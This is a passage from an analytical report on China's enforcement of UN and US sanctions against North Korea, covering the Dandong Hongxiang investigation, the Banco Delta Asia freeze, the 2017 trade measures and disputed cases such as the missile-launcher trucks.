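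The police did not mention North Korea, UN sanctions, KKBC or nuclear goods. They did not name Ma, specify an offence, state a sum of money or disclose that anyone was in custody. They also left out the American visits and presented the case as their own work.

"Economic crimes" is a broad category in China that includes smuggling, money laundering, foreign-exchange fraud and the use of false tax invoices. The police may have needed a broad term because the conduct in the American complaint ended in September 2015, before the UN listed KKBC, which made it an awkward basis for a Chinese sanctions case.

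That left Liaoning's investigators with three possible routes. They could look for dealings with KKBC after 2 March 2016, when its Dandong office was still active. They could look for banned goods. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that China's 2013 export list includes aluminium oxide. The company's two shipments of the material to North Korea may therefore have broken Chinese law if it matched the listed specification. The New York Times wrote that aluminium products appeared to be one target of the investigation. Finally, the investigators could charge Ma with an ordinary business offence unrelated to sanctions, such as invoice fraud.

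The wording was consistent with all three. It allowed the authorities to convict Ma of tax fraud, or to release her, without ever stating whether a Chinese company had breached UN sanctions. The omissions alone show little, because Chinese police often publish very little about open cases, and a provincial department would be unlikely to make a public statement on North Korea policy without orders. It is more telling that nobody in authority supplied the missing information later.

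On 21 September Daily NK quoted an unnamed source who claimed that Ma's company had hidden banned metal and tank battery parts in shipments of apples. The source also claimed that it had sold North Korean military contacts dozens of weapons-making tools at 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) apiece. Two dozen would have cost $36 million, roughly as much as the company's recorded exports to North Korea in an average year. The figure is not impossible, because smuggled goods would not appear in customs records, but US prosecutors did not charge anything of the kind.

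Another Daily NK source said that about 30 people were under investigation, including officials in Dandong's government agencies, and that the authorities had impounded seven of the company's ships at Donggang, a port near Dandong. The number of ships is plausible, since C4ADS had identified ten that people in the group owned or managed. The source also said that Dandong's customs office would be reshuffled for letting banned goods through. Katzeff Silberstein wondered why this would happen only then, when reports of lax enforcement had been appearing for most of the year.

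C4ADS and the Asan Institute released their study on 19 September (20 September in Seoul). Many press reports covered it together with the police investigation, but the police had made their announcement some days earlier, so the study's publication did not cause the announcement.

### Ma loses her seat

Ma lost her seat in the Liaoning provincial congress the same week as the police announcement. She was one of 452 members whose resignations the congress accepted on 17 September. The New York Times reported that the members had bribed their way into the legislature.

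If Ma did anything wrong, however, she more likely sold her vote than bought her seat, judging by a digest of Chinese and Hong Kong press reports by the French Centre for Research on Contemporary China, CEFC (2016). Provincial delegates elect Liaoning's members of the National People's Congress, China's national legislature. In 2013, 45 of the 102 winners bought votes, and on 13 September 2016 the legislature's standing committee annulled their election. Of the 619 provincial delegates who voted, 523 were suspected of taking bribes.

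Her removal is weak evidence about her own case, because the congress lost almost three-quarters of its members and the scandal had causes unrelated to North Korea. Investigators had detained Liaoning's former Communist Party secretary, Wang Min, in March, and the party expelled him in August.

The scandal may still have made Ma easier to prosecute. A congress seat brought business connections and some protection against police detention, according to the reports CEFC collected. Chinese law requires police to get a congress's consent before formally arresting one of its members. If the police detained Ma in August, she was still a member, and no report mentions whether they asked for consent.

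Dandong's leadership was changing too. On 17 September the provincial party announced that it was replacing the city's party secretary, Sun Zhaolin, and moving him to another post. Dandong's government had supported Ma for years. In 2006 she told Southern Weekly, a Chinese newspaper, that "if the political winds really change, our business will be smashed to smithereens."

### The American charges and Beijing's reply

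On 26 September the Justice Department unsealed the complaint and filed its civil forfeiture suit against the money in the 25 Chinese bank accounts. It asked the court in New Jersey to freeze that money while the suit went on. OFAC put the company, Ma, Zhou Jianshu, Hong Jinhua and Luo Chuanxu on its sanctions list the same day. Japan and South Korea also sanctioned the company, according to the United Nations Panel.

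The OFAC listing took effect at once without anyone in China having to act, but the charges and the suit depended on people in China because the defendants and the accounts were there.

Geng Shuang, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, replied on 27 September that China would deal seriously with any company or person found to have broken the regulations. If necessary, it would cooperate with "the relevant country" on the basis of mutual respect and equality. But he said China opposed "so-called long-arm jurisdiction" over its companies and citizens, and had already told the United States so.

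Geng's two positions are compatible because they concern different laws. China claims authority over Ma because she is a Chinese citizen who acted in China, while the United States claims it because her company's payments passed through American banks. China can reject the American claim and still investigate the same payments, even using American evidence, as long as its own police and courts handle the case.

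Beijing was willing to question Ma and perhaps to punish her, but not to let an American court do so. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and its law forbids handing over its own citizens. An agreement in force since 2001 does let each country ask the other for evidence and for help seizing criminal proceeds, but either may refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. Beijing could have invoked that exception for Dandong Hongxiang's dollar payments, since American sanctions on KKBC have no force in China.

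Zhang Liangui, a Korea expert at the Communist Party's Central Party School, made the argument about jurisdiction most directly. He told China Daily that China had jurisdiction and therefore had no obligation to respond to an improper American request. He also thought Washington was handling the case cautiously to avoid angering Beijing, whose help it needed to make the sanctions work. The complaint partly supports this view, since prosecutors accused none of the 12 Chinese banks that held the accounts.

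While its own investigation is open, China can also refuse any request from American prosecutors to interview Ma on the grounds that she is already a suspect at home. That is a fair answer if China goes on to try her, but a much weaker one if it never does, and foreigners have had no way to find out whether there was a trial.

Cheng Xiaohe of Renmin University in Beijing told The New York Times that China had to oblige when the Americans made concrete allegations, but that the case did not point to a sweeping inquiry into trade with North Korea.

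### The American case after 2016

In July 2019, a federal grand jury in Newark indicted the company and the same four people. The charges were much the same as in 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and Chinese Company Indicted for Conspiracy*. The most serious, breach of sanctions and conspiracy to launder money, each carry up to 20 years in prison.

Prosecutors did not explain the timing, but they may have been trying to meet a legal deadline. A complaint is enough for an arrest warrant, but a trial for a serious federal crime normally requires an indictment. Prosecutors generally had five years from the offence to obtain one, and filing a complaint does not extend that period. The alleged conspiracy lasted until September 2015, so much or all of the case might have expired by the autumn of 2020. The indictment allowed prosecutors to pursue the case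 if one of the four ever travelled to a country that would hand them over.

The indictment came about three weeks after Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met on 30 June and agreed to resume their talks, so diplomacy evidently did not hold it back.

A Justice Department spokesman said at the time that the four were not in American custody and were believed to live in China, the Taipei Times reported. This does not establish whether any of them was in a Chinese prison. The department did not mention the Chinese investigation when it announced the 2016 charges or the indictment. John Demers, the assistant attorney general for national security, called the indictment "the first step in bringing them to justice", which suggests that he did not think China had brought them to justice on the American charges. None of the four is known to have appeared in an American court since.

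The result of the forfeiture suit is unknown. No public source shows whether the court froze the money, anyone contested the claim, or the United States collected any of it.

Such suits often go uncontested, and if nobody files a claim to the property, the court can award it to the government by default. In September 2017 the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, did this with a securities account at Pershing LLC, an American brokerage (*Default Judgment and Final Order of Forfeiture*, 2017). A bank branch in Dandong, unlike a brokerage in the United States, does not have to obey such an order.

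Prosecutors would have needed help from the Chinese authorities to collect from the 25 accounts. They could instead have sought the money from the Chinese banks' correspondent accounts in the United States, at the expense of banks they had not accused of anything.

The suit is hard to trace partly because the case number in circulation is probably wrong. The Panel of Experts cited it as "16-vo-1954", which others may take for the docket number 16-cv-1954. But the number appears to come from the prosecutors' own file number. The complaint has "2016V01954" at the top of its first page and a blank where the civil action number should be. The Pershing order has a similar mark, 2016V02357, and a different civil action number, 17-01358. A search of court records for 16-cv-1954 would therefore probably turn up an unrelated case.

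### The Chinese case after 2016

JoongAng reported in late September 2016 that the Chinese authorities were also investigating KKBC's office in Dandong, on the 13th floor of a Hongxiang group building. The newspaper said the office had kept operating in secret after the UN sanctions of March required it to close. China's Foreign Ministry and bank regulator did not answer the Associated Press's questions about this.

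The Panel of Experts supports part of that account. If the Panel's dates are right, a bank kept an office in a Chinese border city for about four months after it was put on the UN list, and local officials could easily have found the office. The Panel did not report who closed the office or whether the staff left on their own.

KKBC kept operating after losing its partner. When the Panel wrote its report, around January 2017, the bank was still connected to SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that banks use to send each other payment messages. In a later report, the Panel cited a government's allegation that Sim Hyon Sop, a KKBC representative in China, had received more than $24 million in laundered cryptocurrency. China denied the allegation, according to NK News.

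The 2017 report is also the best place to look for what Beijing told the UN about Dandong Hongxiang, but its passages on the company record no Chinese reply. The Panel did note China's answers about neighbouring cases. For instance, China said it had revoked the licence of the Dandong office of Korea Heungjin, a sanctioned company, on 10 April 2015. For Dandong Hongxiang, the Panel relied on American documents, the Chinese company register and commercial websites. It did not say whether it had asked Beijing about the company, so the missing reply does not prove that Beijing refused to answer.

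The Panel also noted that no government had reported any action under the asset freeze to the 1718 Committee during the period of its report, so China had reported no freeze of money belonging to KKBC or those acting for it. China may have frozen some without reporting it, but a report to the committee would have been the obvious way to show that the Liaoning investigation was meant to enforce UN sanctions.

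Chinese authorities had recently revoked the registration of Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Logistics, an affiliate in which KKBC was one of two major shareholders. This was the only official Chinese measure the Panel found, and it did not give a date or reason for it. The police investigation is a likely cause, but Chinese registrars also revoke licences for lesser failings, such as not filing reports or ceasing to do business. The public company register listed KKBC's shareholding, which is further evidence that the authorities could have known of the partnership without an American tip.

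Only one source, a Daily NK article written some years later, describes how the Chinese case ended. Daily NK reported that the authorities criminally punished the group's main executives and then freed them, and that the executives kept a low profile before returning to trade with North Korea. It also reported that the Hongxiang group was among several Chinese companies that had sent people to Pyongyang since mid-October of that year to discuss business.

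The claim about the trip comes from a single unnamed source in China. The article gives no source for the claim about the punishment, and it does not name a court, an offence, a sentence or a release date. "Criminally punished" could mean years in prison, a suspended sentence or a fine. Daily NK confirmed from a flight-tracking website that an airline was flying between Beijing and Pyongyang, but this shows only that the trip was possible.

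A conviction of some kind is still plausible. The police had announced that they had evidence, two news organisations had reported Ma's detention, and Chinese courts acquit very few defendants. A quiet release without trial would also fit the public record, particularly if Beijing mainly wanted to stop the dealings with KKBC.

In its report of the group's return to business, Daily NK wrote that the group had sent representatives, but not that Ma or any of the other three was on the plane. The group once had at least six companies, so a visit by one of them would not mean that Dandong Hongxiang itself was trading again. The source did not know what the visitors had discussed, but was sure that it included minerals such as iron ore and coal, which UN resolutions have barred North Korea from exporting since 2017.

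If the report is right, the Chinese case interrupted the group's North Korean business without ending it, and the authorities were willing to let people they had punished return to the same trade. A judgment from a Liaoning court would show what, if anything, Ma was convicted of, and a current extract from the company register would show who now owns the group. Neither has been found, and it is not known whether Ma is still in business.

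## In which other cases has Beijing acted?

Apart from the Hongxiang investigation, authorities in mainland China and Macau have acted against North Korean business on about a dozen known occasions since 2003. They have stopped shipments, closed accounts and businesses, and in rare cases arrested people.

Some measures harm a facilitator much more than others. A trader whose shipment is stopped loses one cargo. A trader who loses a bank account can try another bank, and the owner of a closed business can register a new company. A prison sentence is much harder to get around, and a trial normally produces a judgment that names the offence.

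| When | What happened | Kind of action | Who carried it out | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer or September 2003 | Halt of a chemical shipment | Shipment | Unnamed border authorities | One cargo |
| 2005–2007 | Freeze on 50 accounts at Banco Delta Asia | Account | Macau's government | 16 to 21 months |
| September 2006 | Arrest of two suspected uranium smugglers | Person | Police, presumably | Outcome unknown |
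| October 2006 | Suspension of dealings with North Korea | Account | Large state banks | About a month |
| July 2009 | Seizure of vanadium | Shipment | Customs | One cargo |
| April 2013 | Closure of the Foreign Trade Bank's account | Account | Bank of China | Unknown |
| February 2017 | Halt to coal imports | Shipment | Commerce Ministry | Overtaken by a full UN ban in August 2017 |
| September 2017 | Limits on North Korean bank customers | Account | Central bank | Unknown |
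| January 2018 | Closure of North Korean businesses | Business | Commerce Ministry | Eight months for one restaurant |

### A chemical shipment in 2003

In February 2004 the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported that China had seized tributyl phosphate from a train bound for North Korea in the summer of 2003. The chemical is a solvent used to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, though it also has ordinary industrial uses. The newspaper also reported that the CIA had suspected the cargo, which implies that Beijing acted on an American tip.

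American intelligence confirmed part of this story. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Unclassified Report to Congress on the Acquisition of Technology*, which covers the second half of 2003, lists among China's "positive steps" that it stopped a shipment of chemicals at the North Korean border in September. The chemicals could have been used in the North's nuclear programme. The report doesn't name the chemical or the sender, or mention a tip. The two accounts probably describe the same cargo, but only the newspaper reports an American role.

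No UN sanctions on North Korea existed in 2003, so China must have relied on its own export rules or on a direct order. Customs officers are the most likely to have stopped the train. It is unknown whether anyone punished the sender.

The seizure may have done little to slow the weapons programme. American press reports in December 2002 said that a company in Dalian had already sold the North 20 tons of the same chemical. In October 2003 Pyongyang announced that it had finished reprocessing its 8,000 spent fuel rods by the end of June. If so, the seized cargo would have arrived too late to help reprocess them.

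In June 2005, China reportedly stopped a delivery by refusing to let an Iranian cargo plane cross its airspace. The plane had landed in North Korea, allegedly to collect missile components.

### Banco Delta Asia, 2005–2007

Banco Delta Asia was a small, family-owned bank in Macau. Macau is Chinese territory but has its own laws and banking regulator, so a decision there is not necessarily Beijing's.

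The regulator issued warnings in September 2004, before Washington acted publicly, but the bank kept accepting suspicious cash and gold business, according to South China Morning Post's *Macau bank did not deal in fake notes*. Los Angeles Times' *No more gambling on North Korea* reports that American officials had also complained to the local authorities about North Korean activity in Macau and got little response.

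In September 2005 the US Treasury declared the bank a money-laundering concern and proposed to bar US banks from holding correspondent accounts for it. Depositors withdrew $133 million in six days, about a third of the bank's deposits, and Macau's government took over the bank. The authorities drafted new money-laundering laws and froze 50 accounts, holding about $25 million, that belonged to North Korean banks, companies and individuals.

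Sources disagree about when the freeze began. The Los Angeles Times dates it to February 2006. According to China Daily's *Macao bank denies money laundering charges* (2007), Stanley Au, who headed the bank, said it had voluntarily ended its North Korean accounts in September 2005, when regulators took over its business. The customers may have lost access to their accounts in September, and the formal freeze may have come later.

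The effect on North Korea went well beyond $25 million, because other banks became afraid and dropped North Korean customers too. Nigel Cowie, the British manager of Daedong Credit Bank in Pyongyang, said the impact was severe and had hurt a lot of legitimate business. A South Korean businessman estimated that the number of North Koreans in Macau had dropped from more than 100 to a handful.

Jokwang Trading, a North Korean company long suspected of being a front, closed its Macau headquarters. Local business sources told the Los Angeles Times that most of its staff had moved to Zhuhai, just across the border in mainland China. If so, the crackdown in Macau pushed the company into territory that Beijing governs directly.

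Lawyers for the Macau authorities told the Treasury in February 2006 that a criminal investigation was likely, and that Macau would confiscate the money if its courts linked the accounts to illegal activity. Proving such a link would have been difficult. An audit found that the bank's staff often knew little about the business behind large cash deals, and that the records did not allow a firm conclusion about money laundering.

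North Korea eventually got its money back. By March 2007, the talks Beijing was hosting on the North's nuclear programme had stalled over the $25 million. Washington was willing to see the funds released, but that month it also finalised its ban on the bank, to the "deep regret" of the Macau authorities, according to The Washington Times (2007).

The remaining problem was to find a bank that would take the money. China Daily reported that the only bank approached was the Bank of China, which expressed "grave concerns". China's main foreign-exchange bank thus balked at the payment even though its own government's diplomacy depended on it. Russia's envoy to the talks said that Washington should guarantee that nobody would face sanctions for handling the transfer. The money went through Russia in June 2007.

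### After the nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009

In July 2006 the White House confirmed reports that China had frozen North Korean assets at the Bank of China in late 2005, during the Macau affair. China was responding to the counterfeiting of its currency, so the freeze was as much about protecting that currency as about sanctions.

After North Korea conducted its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, China's large state banks suspended financial dealings with it. They relaxed the restrictions around mid-November. The Foreign Ministry denied ordering the banks to stop "normal" commercial transactions, but it did not deny the suspension. Customs officers also reportedly inspected border traffic more closely.

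North Korea conducted a second nuclear test in May 2009, and the Security Council tightened its sanctions in June. In late July Dandong's daily newspaper, Dandong Ribao, reported that customs officers had confiscated vanadium bound for North Korea. The metal strengthens steel and has both military and civilian uses. The report was unusual because it came from local Chinese media, whereas news of the 2003 seizure had come from Japan and the United States. It is not known who was sending the vanadium or whether they faced charges.

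That same month a mining-machinery company in Shenyang suspended work on a mine in North Korea. Its partner there was under UN sanctions. Nobody has established whether the company decided this itself or followed an instruction.

KKBC's Dandong office reportedly closed in August 2009, the month OFAC listed the bank. But it was paying Dandong Hongxiang again by October, so it either never closed or soon reopened. Reports that a North Korean business in China has closed therefore need checking against what the business did afterwards.

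The official trade figures also became harder to use in 2009, when Chinese customs moved trade with North Korea into a category called "Other Asia, Not Elsewhere Specified" from August to November, according to Haggard and Zhang. During those months, the data no longer listed North Korea's trade separately, which obscured any effect of the new sanctions.

### The Foreign Trade Bank's account, 2013

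The Foreign Trade Bank is North Korea's main foreign-exchange bank. OFAC listed it on 11 March 2013, a month after the third nuclear test. China opposed adding it to the UN list, so Chinese banks had no UN duty to freeze its assets.

On 7 May the Bank of China nevertheless announced, in one sentence, that it had issued a notice closing the Foreign Trade Bank's account and had stopped handling transfers connected with it. A spokeswoman said the account had closed by the end of April. She would not say whether the bank had frozen the balance or returned it, according to press reports collected in NK Econ Watch's *Chinese Banks cut ties with DPRK Foreign Trade Bank* (2013). If the bank returned the money, the Foreign Trade Bank could deposit it somewhere else.

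Accounts differ on who made the decision. Glyn Davies, the American envoy for North Korea policy, said the bank had taken a "significant step" but the decision was not the Chinese government's. Ruan Zongze, a former Chinese diplomat, said the government was responding to a recent UN resolution, not to American pressure. Asahi Shimbun's sources said all four of China's largest state banks had suspended transfers to North Korea on direct instruction from a government agency. A source close to the Bank of China said this was the agency that manages foreign-currency trade.

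The four banks were most likely following an instruction. Asahi Shimbun's sources were anonymous, but the banks are unlikely to have taken the same step at about the same time by chance. Fear of American penalties might have had a similar effect, but it would not explain why the sources mentioned an instruction.

Some trade suffered, and one company in Dandong could no longer send money to North Korea. But a smaller bank in northeastern China said it was still making large transfers across the border, and a diplomat in Beijing said much of the trade used cash or barter anyway. More than a dozen trading firms reported closer checks on shipments but little change in the flow of goods, according to VOA.

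Aid agencies had more trouble. Welthungerhilfe, a German charity, could not make its usual transfers, so it carried cash into North Korea. It also sent €500,000 to Chinese or North Korean accounts in China to pay for building supplies. So although the large banks had stopped sending money to Pyongyang, people could still pay inside China for North Korean purchases.

A similar measure followed North Korea's fourth nuclear test in 2016. *Chinese banks freeze North Korean accounts* (Macau Daily Times, 2016) cites a South Korean report that Chinese banks near the border had begun freezing accounts held by North Koreans. A South Korean government spokesman said the North was thought to trade with China in cash or through accounts in other people's names. Freezing accounts in North Korean names would not stop either kind of payment.

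### The measures of 2017

Until 2017 Beijing had mostly acted against single cargoes and banks. It then began to restrict whole categories of trade, starting with coal.

An American official told the US Senate in September 2016 that coal sales to China earned North Korea about $1 billion a year, roughly a third of its export income. Beijing insisted at the time that the trade was legal, according to Reuters' *China to punish those involved in N.Korea sanctions breaches if found* (2016). On 18 February 2017 the Commerce Ministry announced that China would import no more North Korean coal for the rest of the year. The suspension implemented a UN resolution from the previous November, which had capped the North's coal exports at about $400 million a year. In August the Security Council banned those exports entirely.

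North Korea kept selling coal by disguising where it came from. It used false documents, moved cargo through other countries' ports and manipulated ships' tracking signals, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2018). The Panel found that North Korea earned nearly $200 million between January and September 2017 from selling banned goods of all kinds to all buyers, not only Chinese ones.

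In September 2017 news agencies reported that the People's Bank of China had told banks to stop accepting new North Korean customers and to wind down loans to existing ones. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and the instruction is not public. In early 2018 the UN Panel of Experts still counted more than 30 representatives of North Korean financial institutions in the Middle East and Asia, who controlled accounts and dealt in bulk cash.

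The order to close North Korean businesses was much more public. Resolution 2375, adopted on 11 September 2017, gave governments 120 days to close joint ventures with North Koreans. China's Commerce Ministry issued a notice applying the deadline, which fell on 9 January 2018. The authorities could find these businesses without a foreign tip, because Chinese company registers list shareholders and many of the restaurants among them advertised themselves as North Korean.

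Over the same period, Chinese customs recorded a steep fall in trade with North Korea, from about $5.1 billion in 2017 to $2.4 billion in 2018. China's imports dropped by 88 percent, from about $1.7 billion to $0.2 billion, and its exports fell by about a third, from $3.3 billion to $2.2 billion. The press now measures the recovery in trade against the pre-pandemic total of $2.79 billion in 2019, when sanctions had already cut trade roughly in half.

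These customs figures cannot show whether the closure order worked, because they count goods that cross the border, while the order applied to restaurants, hotels and joint ventures inside China. Trade fell mainly because of the bans on goods such as coal, seafood and textiles.

The customs data also exaggerate the fall, because some of the trade moved into smuggling. Haggard and Zhang see a trace of sanctions evasion even in China's own data, where iron and steel made up 46.2 percent of North Korea's recorded exports in 2021, although the volumes were very small. North Korea also turned to minerals that the UN had not banned. Its molybdenum exports rose from nothing in 2021 to $13.6 million in 2022.

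Even so, the goods bans had a larger and longer-lasting effect than anything Beijing had done before. North Korea's recorded exports to China had not recovered by the end of 2023.

### The Chilbosan Hotel

The closure order covered the Chilbosan Hotel in Shenyang, the alleged base for North Korean hackers, because it was a joint venture between Dandong Hongxiang and a North Korean body. The hotel had stayed open for almost 16 months after the Liaoning police announced their investigation of the company.

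On 9 January 2018, the day of the deadline, a notice on the front gate announced that the business was closing because of administrative requirements. Cui (2018) reported the closure in *Famous DPRK restaurant in northeast China closes down* for CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. The article refers to a restaurant in some places and a hotel in others, so the notice may have concerned only the restaurant. But the order applied to the whole joint venture, and Cui names the hotel among the businesses affected.

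Neither the notice, as reported, nor the Foreign Ministry's comments that day mentioned hacking. The order closed the Chilbosan because North Koreans owned it, so the closure isn't evidence that Beijing believed the hacking allegation or acted on it. Any hackers who worked there could have moved to another building with an internet connection.

It is unclear what happened to the hotel next, and it may have reopened under another name. The North Korean shareholder could have sold its stake to a Chinese buyer, who could then have run the hotel legally. Or it could have transferred the stake to someone who secretly held it on its behalf, which would have broken the UN resolution. The company register would show a Chinese owner in both cases, so an investigator would need to know who received the profits to tell them apart.

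Another North Korean business in Shenyang, a large restaurant on Xita Street called the Morangwan, closed on 8 January 2018 but was serving customers again that September, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean restaurants back in business in China*. Several other North Korean restaurants in China were preparing to reopen. The newspaper linked this to better relations after three summits between China and North Korea that year.

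The UN ban on joint ventures had not changed. The Morangwan may have found a Chinese owner, or the authorities may have stopped enforcing the order. The Korea Times still described the Morangwan as a North Korean establishment, which makes the second explanation somewhat more likely.

### Arrests and trials

Arrests are rare in these cases. On 22 October 2006, two weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test, Chinese media reported that two people had been arrested for smuggling uranium. The arrests were made in September, so they were not a response to the test, although the decision to publicise them may have been. The uranium may have come from North Korea, so the pair were apparently not supplying the country. Their fate is unknown.

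The Hongxiang investigation is the closest China is known to have come to prosecuting a major supplier, and no judgment from it is public. Two days after the United States unsealed its charges against the company, Daniel Fried, the State Department's sanctions coordinator, told the Senate that it would be better if China took such action itself. China's Foreign Ministry answered the next day that the country would punish violators "if there is verified evidence of violations", according to Reuters.

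No Chinese court judgment has come to light in any of the other cases either. But small-time smugglers in Dandong may well have gone to prison for supplying North Korea without anyone abroad noticing. Prosecutors can charge a smuggler with an ordinary customs offence, and the judgment need not mention UN sanctions. Chinese courts also keep some cases out of their public database, including those that involve state secrets.

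A major trader's trial would be harder to overlook, though Daily NK's account of the Hongxiang case suggests that it is not impossible.

There is little sign of tougher enforcement since 2024. The clearest is that the Liaoning garment factory could not get permission to bring in North Korean workers, according to Daily NK. The MSMT estimates that thousands of other workers kept arriving. Nobody is known to have been charged in the factory case, and no well-documented prosecution of an employer, labour broker or smuggler has emerged from this period.

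Outsiders may be missing some of what China does, since it no longer has a UN panel to tell about its measures.

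## In which cases has Beijing denied the evidence or taken no visible action?

Since 2012, foreign governments, UN investigators and researchers have made at least eight public allegations about North Korean business in China that Beijing either disputed or took no visible action on. In its known replies to such allegations, China has said that it found no offence, that the goods were civilian, or that the sanctions were unilateral. In many cases no reply is on record.

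| Public since | Case | Who made the allegation | Main evidence | China's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Heavy trucks used as missile launchers | Japanese press, UN Panel | Parade pictures, sale documents | The trucks were civilian |
| 2017 | Sun Sidong's trading and shipping companies | C4ADS | Customs data, company registers | None recorded |
| 2017 | Chi Yupeng's coal company | C4ADS, US prosecutors | Customs data, dollar payments | None recorded |
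| 2017 | Bank of Dandong | US Treasury | Dollar payments | None recorded |
| 2020 | Secret branches of the Foreign Trade Bank | US prosecutors | Dollar payments, front companies | None recorded |
| 2020 | Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong | US prosecutors | Cryptocurrency transfers | None recorded |
| 2023 | Sim Hyon Sop | A UN member state | That state's information, a US indictment | No illegal activity found |
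| 2025 | Liaoning China Trade Industry | US Treasury | Unpublished | None recorded |

"None recorded" means only that the accusers' documents do not include a reply. Most of those documents are American, and the US government rarely publishes the other side's reply, so Beijing may have responded elsewhere.

### The missile launchers

On 15 April 2012 North Korea paraded a new missile, the KN-08, on eight-axle vehicles built to carry, raise and fire it. Mobile launchers are valuable because they are hard to find and destroy. Within minutes of the broadcast, Chinese bloggers were posting pictures of a matching Chinese truck, the WS51200, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. The truck's maker, Wanshan, belongs to the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC).

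UN image analysts compared the parade pictures with Wanshan's advertising. The cabs, fenders, exhausts, fuel tanks and tyres matched exactly, according to a UN Panel of Experts report (2013).

In October 2012 China acknowledged to the 1718 Committee that Wanshan had exported six "lumber transporters" to North Korea in 2011. It said the trucks could not carry or launch missiles, and that the sale had broken neither UN sanctions nor Chinese law. It later gave the Panel the buyer's end-user certificate, a signed promise about how the goods will be used. In the certificate, dated 5 November 2010, a trading company under North Korea's forestry ministry said the six trucks were for moving timber.

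The parade pictures make it hard to believe that the trucks could not carry missiles, although two Panel members doubted that the vehicles shown were working launchers. China's legal argument is stronger. The UN ban covered vehicles "designed or modified" to carry or launch missiles above a certain size. If Wanshan sold ordinary heavy trucks and the North Koreans added the launching gear, the sale may have been lawful. American diplomats told the Panel in February 2013 that they too understood that only trucks had been exported. The Panel thought North Korea had most likely broken its promise deliberately and converted the trucks, but said the details of the sale remained unclear.

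Those details raise doubts about how carefully anyone in China checked the buyer. On 19 October 2010, about two weeks before the date on the certificate, CASIC announced its first export contract for the WS51200 with a non-governmental foreign customer. The two sides had been negotiating since 2008, and the contract was worth 30 million yuan. If this was the North Korean order, each truck cost 5 million yuan (about $750,000), a high price for a vehicle meant to haul logs. CASIC's description of the customer as non-governmental is also odd, because a ministry's trading company signed the certificate.

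Mark Hibbs, a nuclear trade specialist at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, set out the points for and against China's account of the sale in *China and the POE DPRK Report* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). In China's favour, the forestry ministry had no known part in the missile programme, the truck was not on any Chinese control list, and the company had advertised the export on its own website, which would have been unlikely if it meant to deceive anyone. Against that, Wanshan had previously sold this type of vehicle only to the Chinese army, and the trucks were too big for North Korean forest roads. An export official with access to the file and the authority to stop the sale would have noticed that the only previous buyer was the army.

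Hibbs doubted that such officials had that authority. In his account, these officials were willing to act against private traders, but state-owned companies with army connections had more leeway. He also wrote that China had agreed to the Panel's 2012 report only if it did not mention the Chinese export. He did not name his informants, but the published report fits their account, since it showed a picture of the vehicle without identifying China as the source. A year later the Panel published the full story, partly from documents that China had supplied.

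Nobody in China is known to have been penalized for the sale. Five years later, Chinese-made trucks again carried missiles in a Pyongyang parade, this time trucks made by Sinotruk, according to Shephard Media's *UN reports on North Korea challenges*.

### Sun Sidong and Chi Yupeng

After the Dandong Hongxiang case, C4ADS looked for similar companies. In *Risky Business*, Thompson (2017) noted how people in known cases had arranged their companies and shipments, then looked for the same patterns in records of Chinese trade with North Korea from 2013 to 2016. When a company stood out, he searched registers in China and Hong Kong for its owners and directors, and for other companies that used the same addresses, telephone numbers or email accounts.

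Thompson counted only 5,233 companies in China that had traded with North Korea in those four years, whereas 67,163 exported to South Korea in 2016 alone. The ten largest importers of North Korean goods had almost 30 percent of the market in 2016. He concluded that action against a few central companies could disrupt much of North Korea's foreign purchasing.

The businessman Sun Sidong owned 97 percent of Dandong Dongyuan Industrial, which exported $28.5 million of goods to North Korea over four years. In June 2016 the company sent a shipment worth $790,000 under the customs code for radio navigation equipment. Specialists at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, said the code could cover vehicle navigation systems and possibly missile guidance devices.

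The customs record does not show which of these Sun sold. Dongyuan was registered to sell cars, among other things, so car navigation units are plausible. At $200 each, the shipment would have held about 4,000 units. That seems like a lot for North Korea, but it is not impossible.

On 11 August 2016, Egypt seized the *Jie Shun*, a ship from North Korea carrying 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under a cargo of iron ore. Sun Sidong's Hong Kong company had owned the ship until August 2014. When it was seized, it belonged to a company owned by Sun Sihong, a business partner who gave an address in the same apartment complex. Thompson could not confirm that the two were related. The ownership records also don't show that Sun Sidong knew about the weapons, since his company had given up the ship two years earlier.

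Thompson linked Sun to a much larger trader, Chi Yupeng, through an email address. Only four companies in the Chinese register used it, two of them Sun's and two Chi's. With so few companies, the address is less likely to have come from a filing agent who works for many clients. The two men may have shared an accountant or an office, or they may have been partners. Thompson cautioned that the shared address did not prove collusion or a crime.

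Coal made up 97 percent of the imports of Chi's main company, Dandong Zhicheng Metallic Material. In 2016 the company bought 9.19 percent of North Korea's exports to China. Most of this trade was lawful when it took place, because the UN did not ban North Korean coal exports outright until August 2017.

That month the US Justice Department filed a forfeiture suit against money belonging to Dandong Zhicheng and a similar suit against two companies in Singapore, seeking more than $11 million in total. Prosecutors alleged that Dandong Zhicheng's coal business involved dollar payments for the benefit of North Korea's ruling Workers' Party, which was under US sanctions, according to FinCEN's *Advisory on North Korea’s Use of the International Financial System* (2017).

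Like Dandong Hongxiang, Chi's company was a large private trader in Dandong, and American prosecutors accused both of moving dollars for a sanctioned North Korean entity. Yet no Chinese police investigation of Chi is known. The two cases are an imperfect test of selective enforcement, because the UN had listed KKBC but not the Workers' Party as a whole. China's suspension of coal imports in February 2017 had also cut off most of Chi's North Korean business six months before the American suit, without any case against him.

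The case of Fan Mintian, a shipping operator, is better evidence that China let a known facilitator keep operating. In 2014 the UN Panel named him as an owner of a Dalian shipping company. The company had reportedly run a ship that the US Navy stopped in 2011 on suspicion of carrying missile parts to Myanmar. In 2016 Fan held the safety-management certificate for the *Jie Shun*. Chinese officials may have questioned or warned him, but they evidently did not put him out of business.

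### The Bank of Dandong and the Foreign Trade Bank

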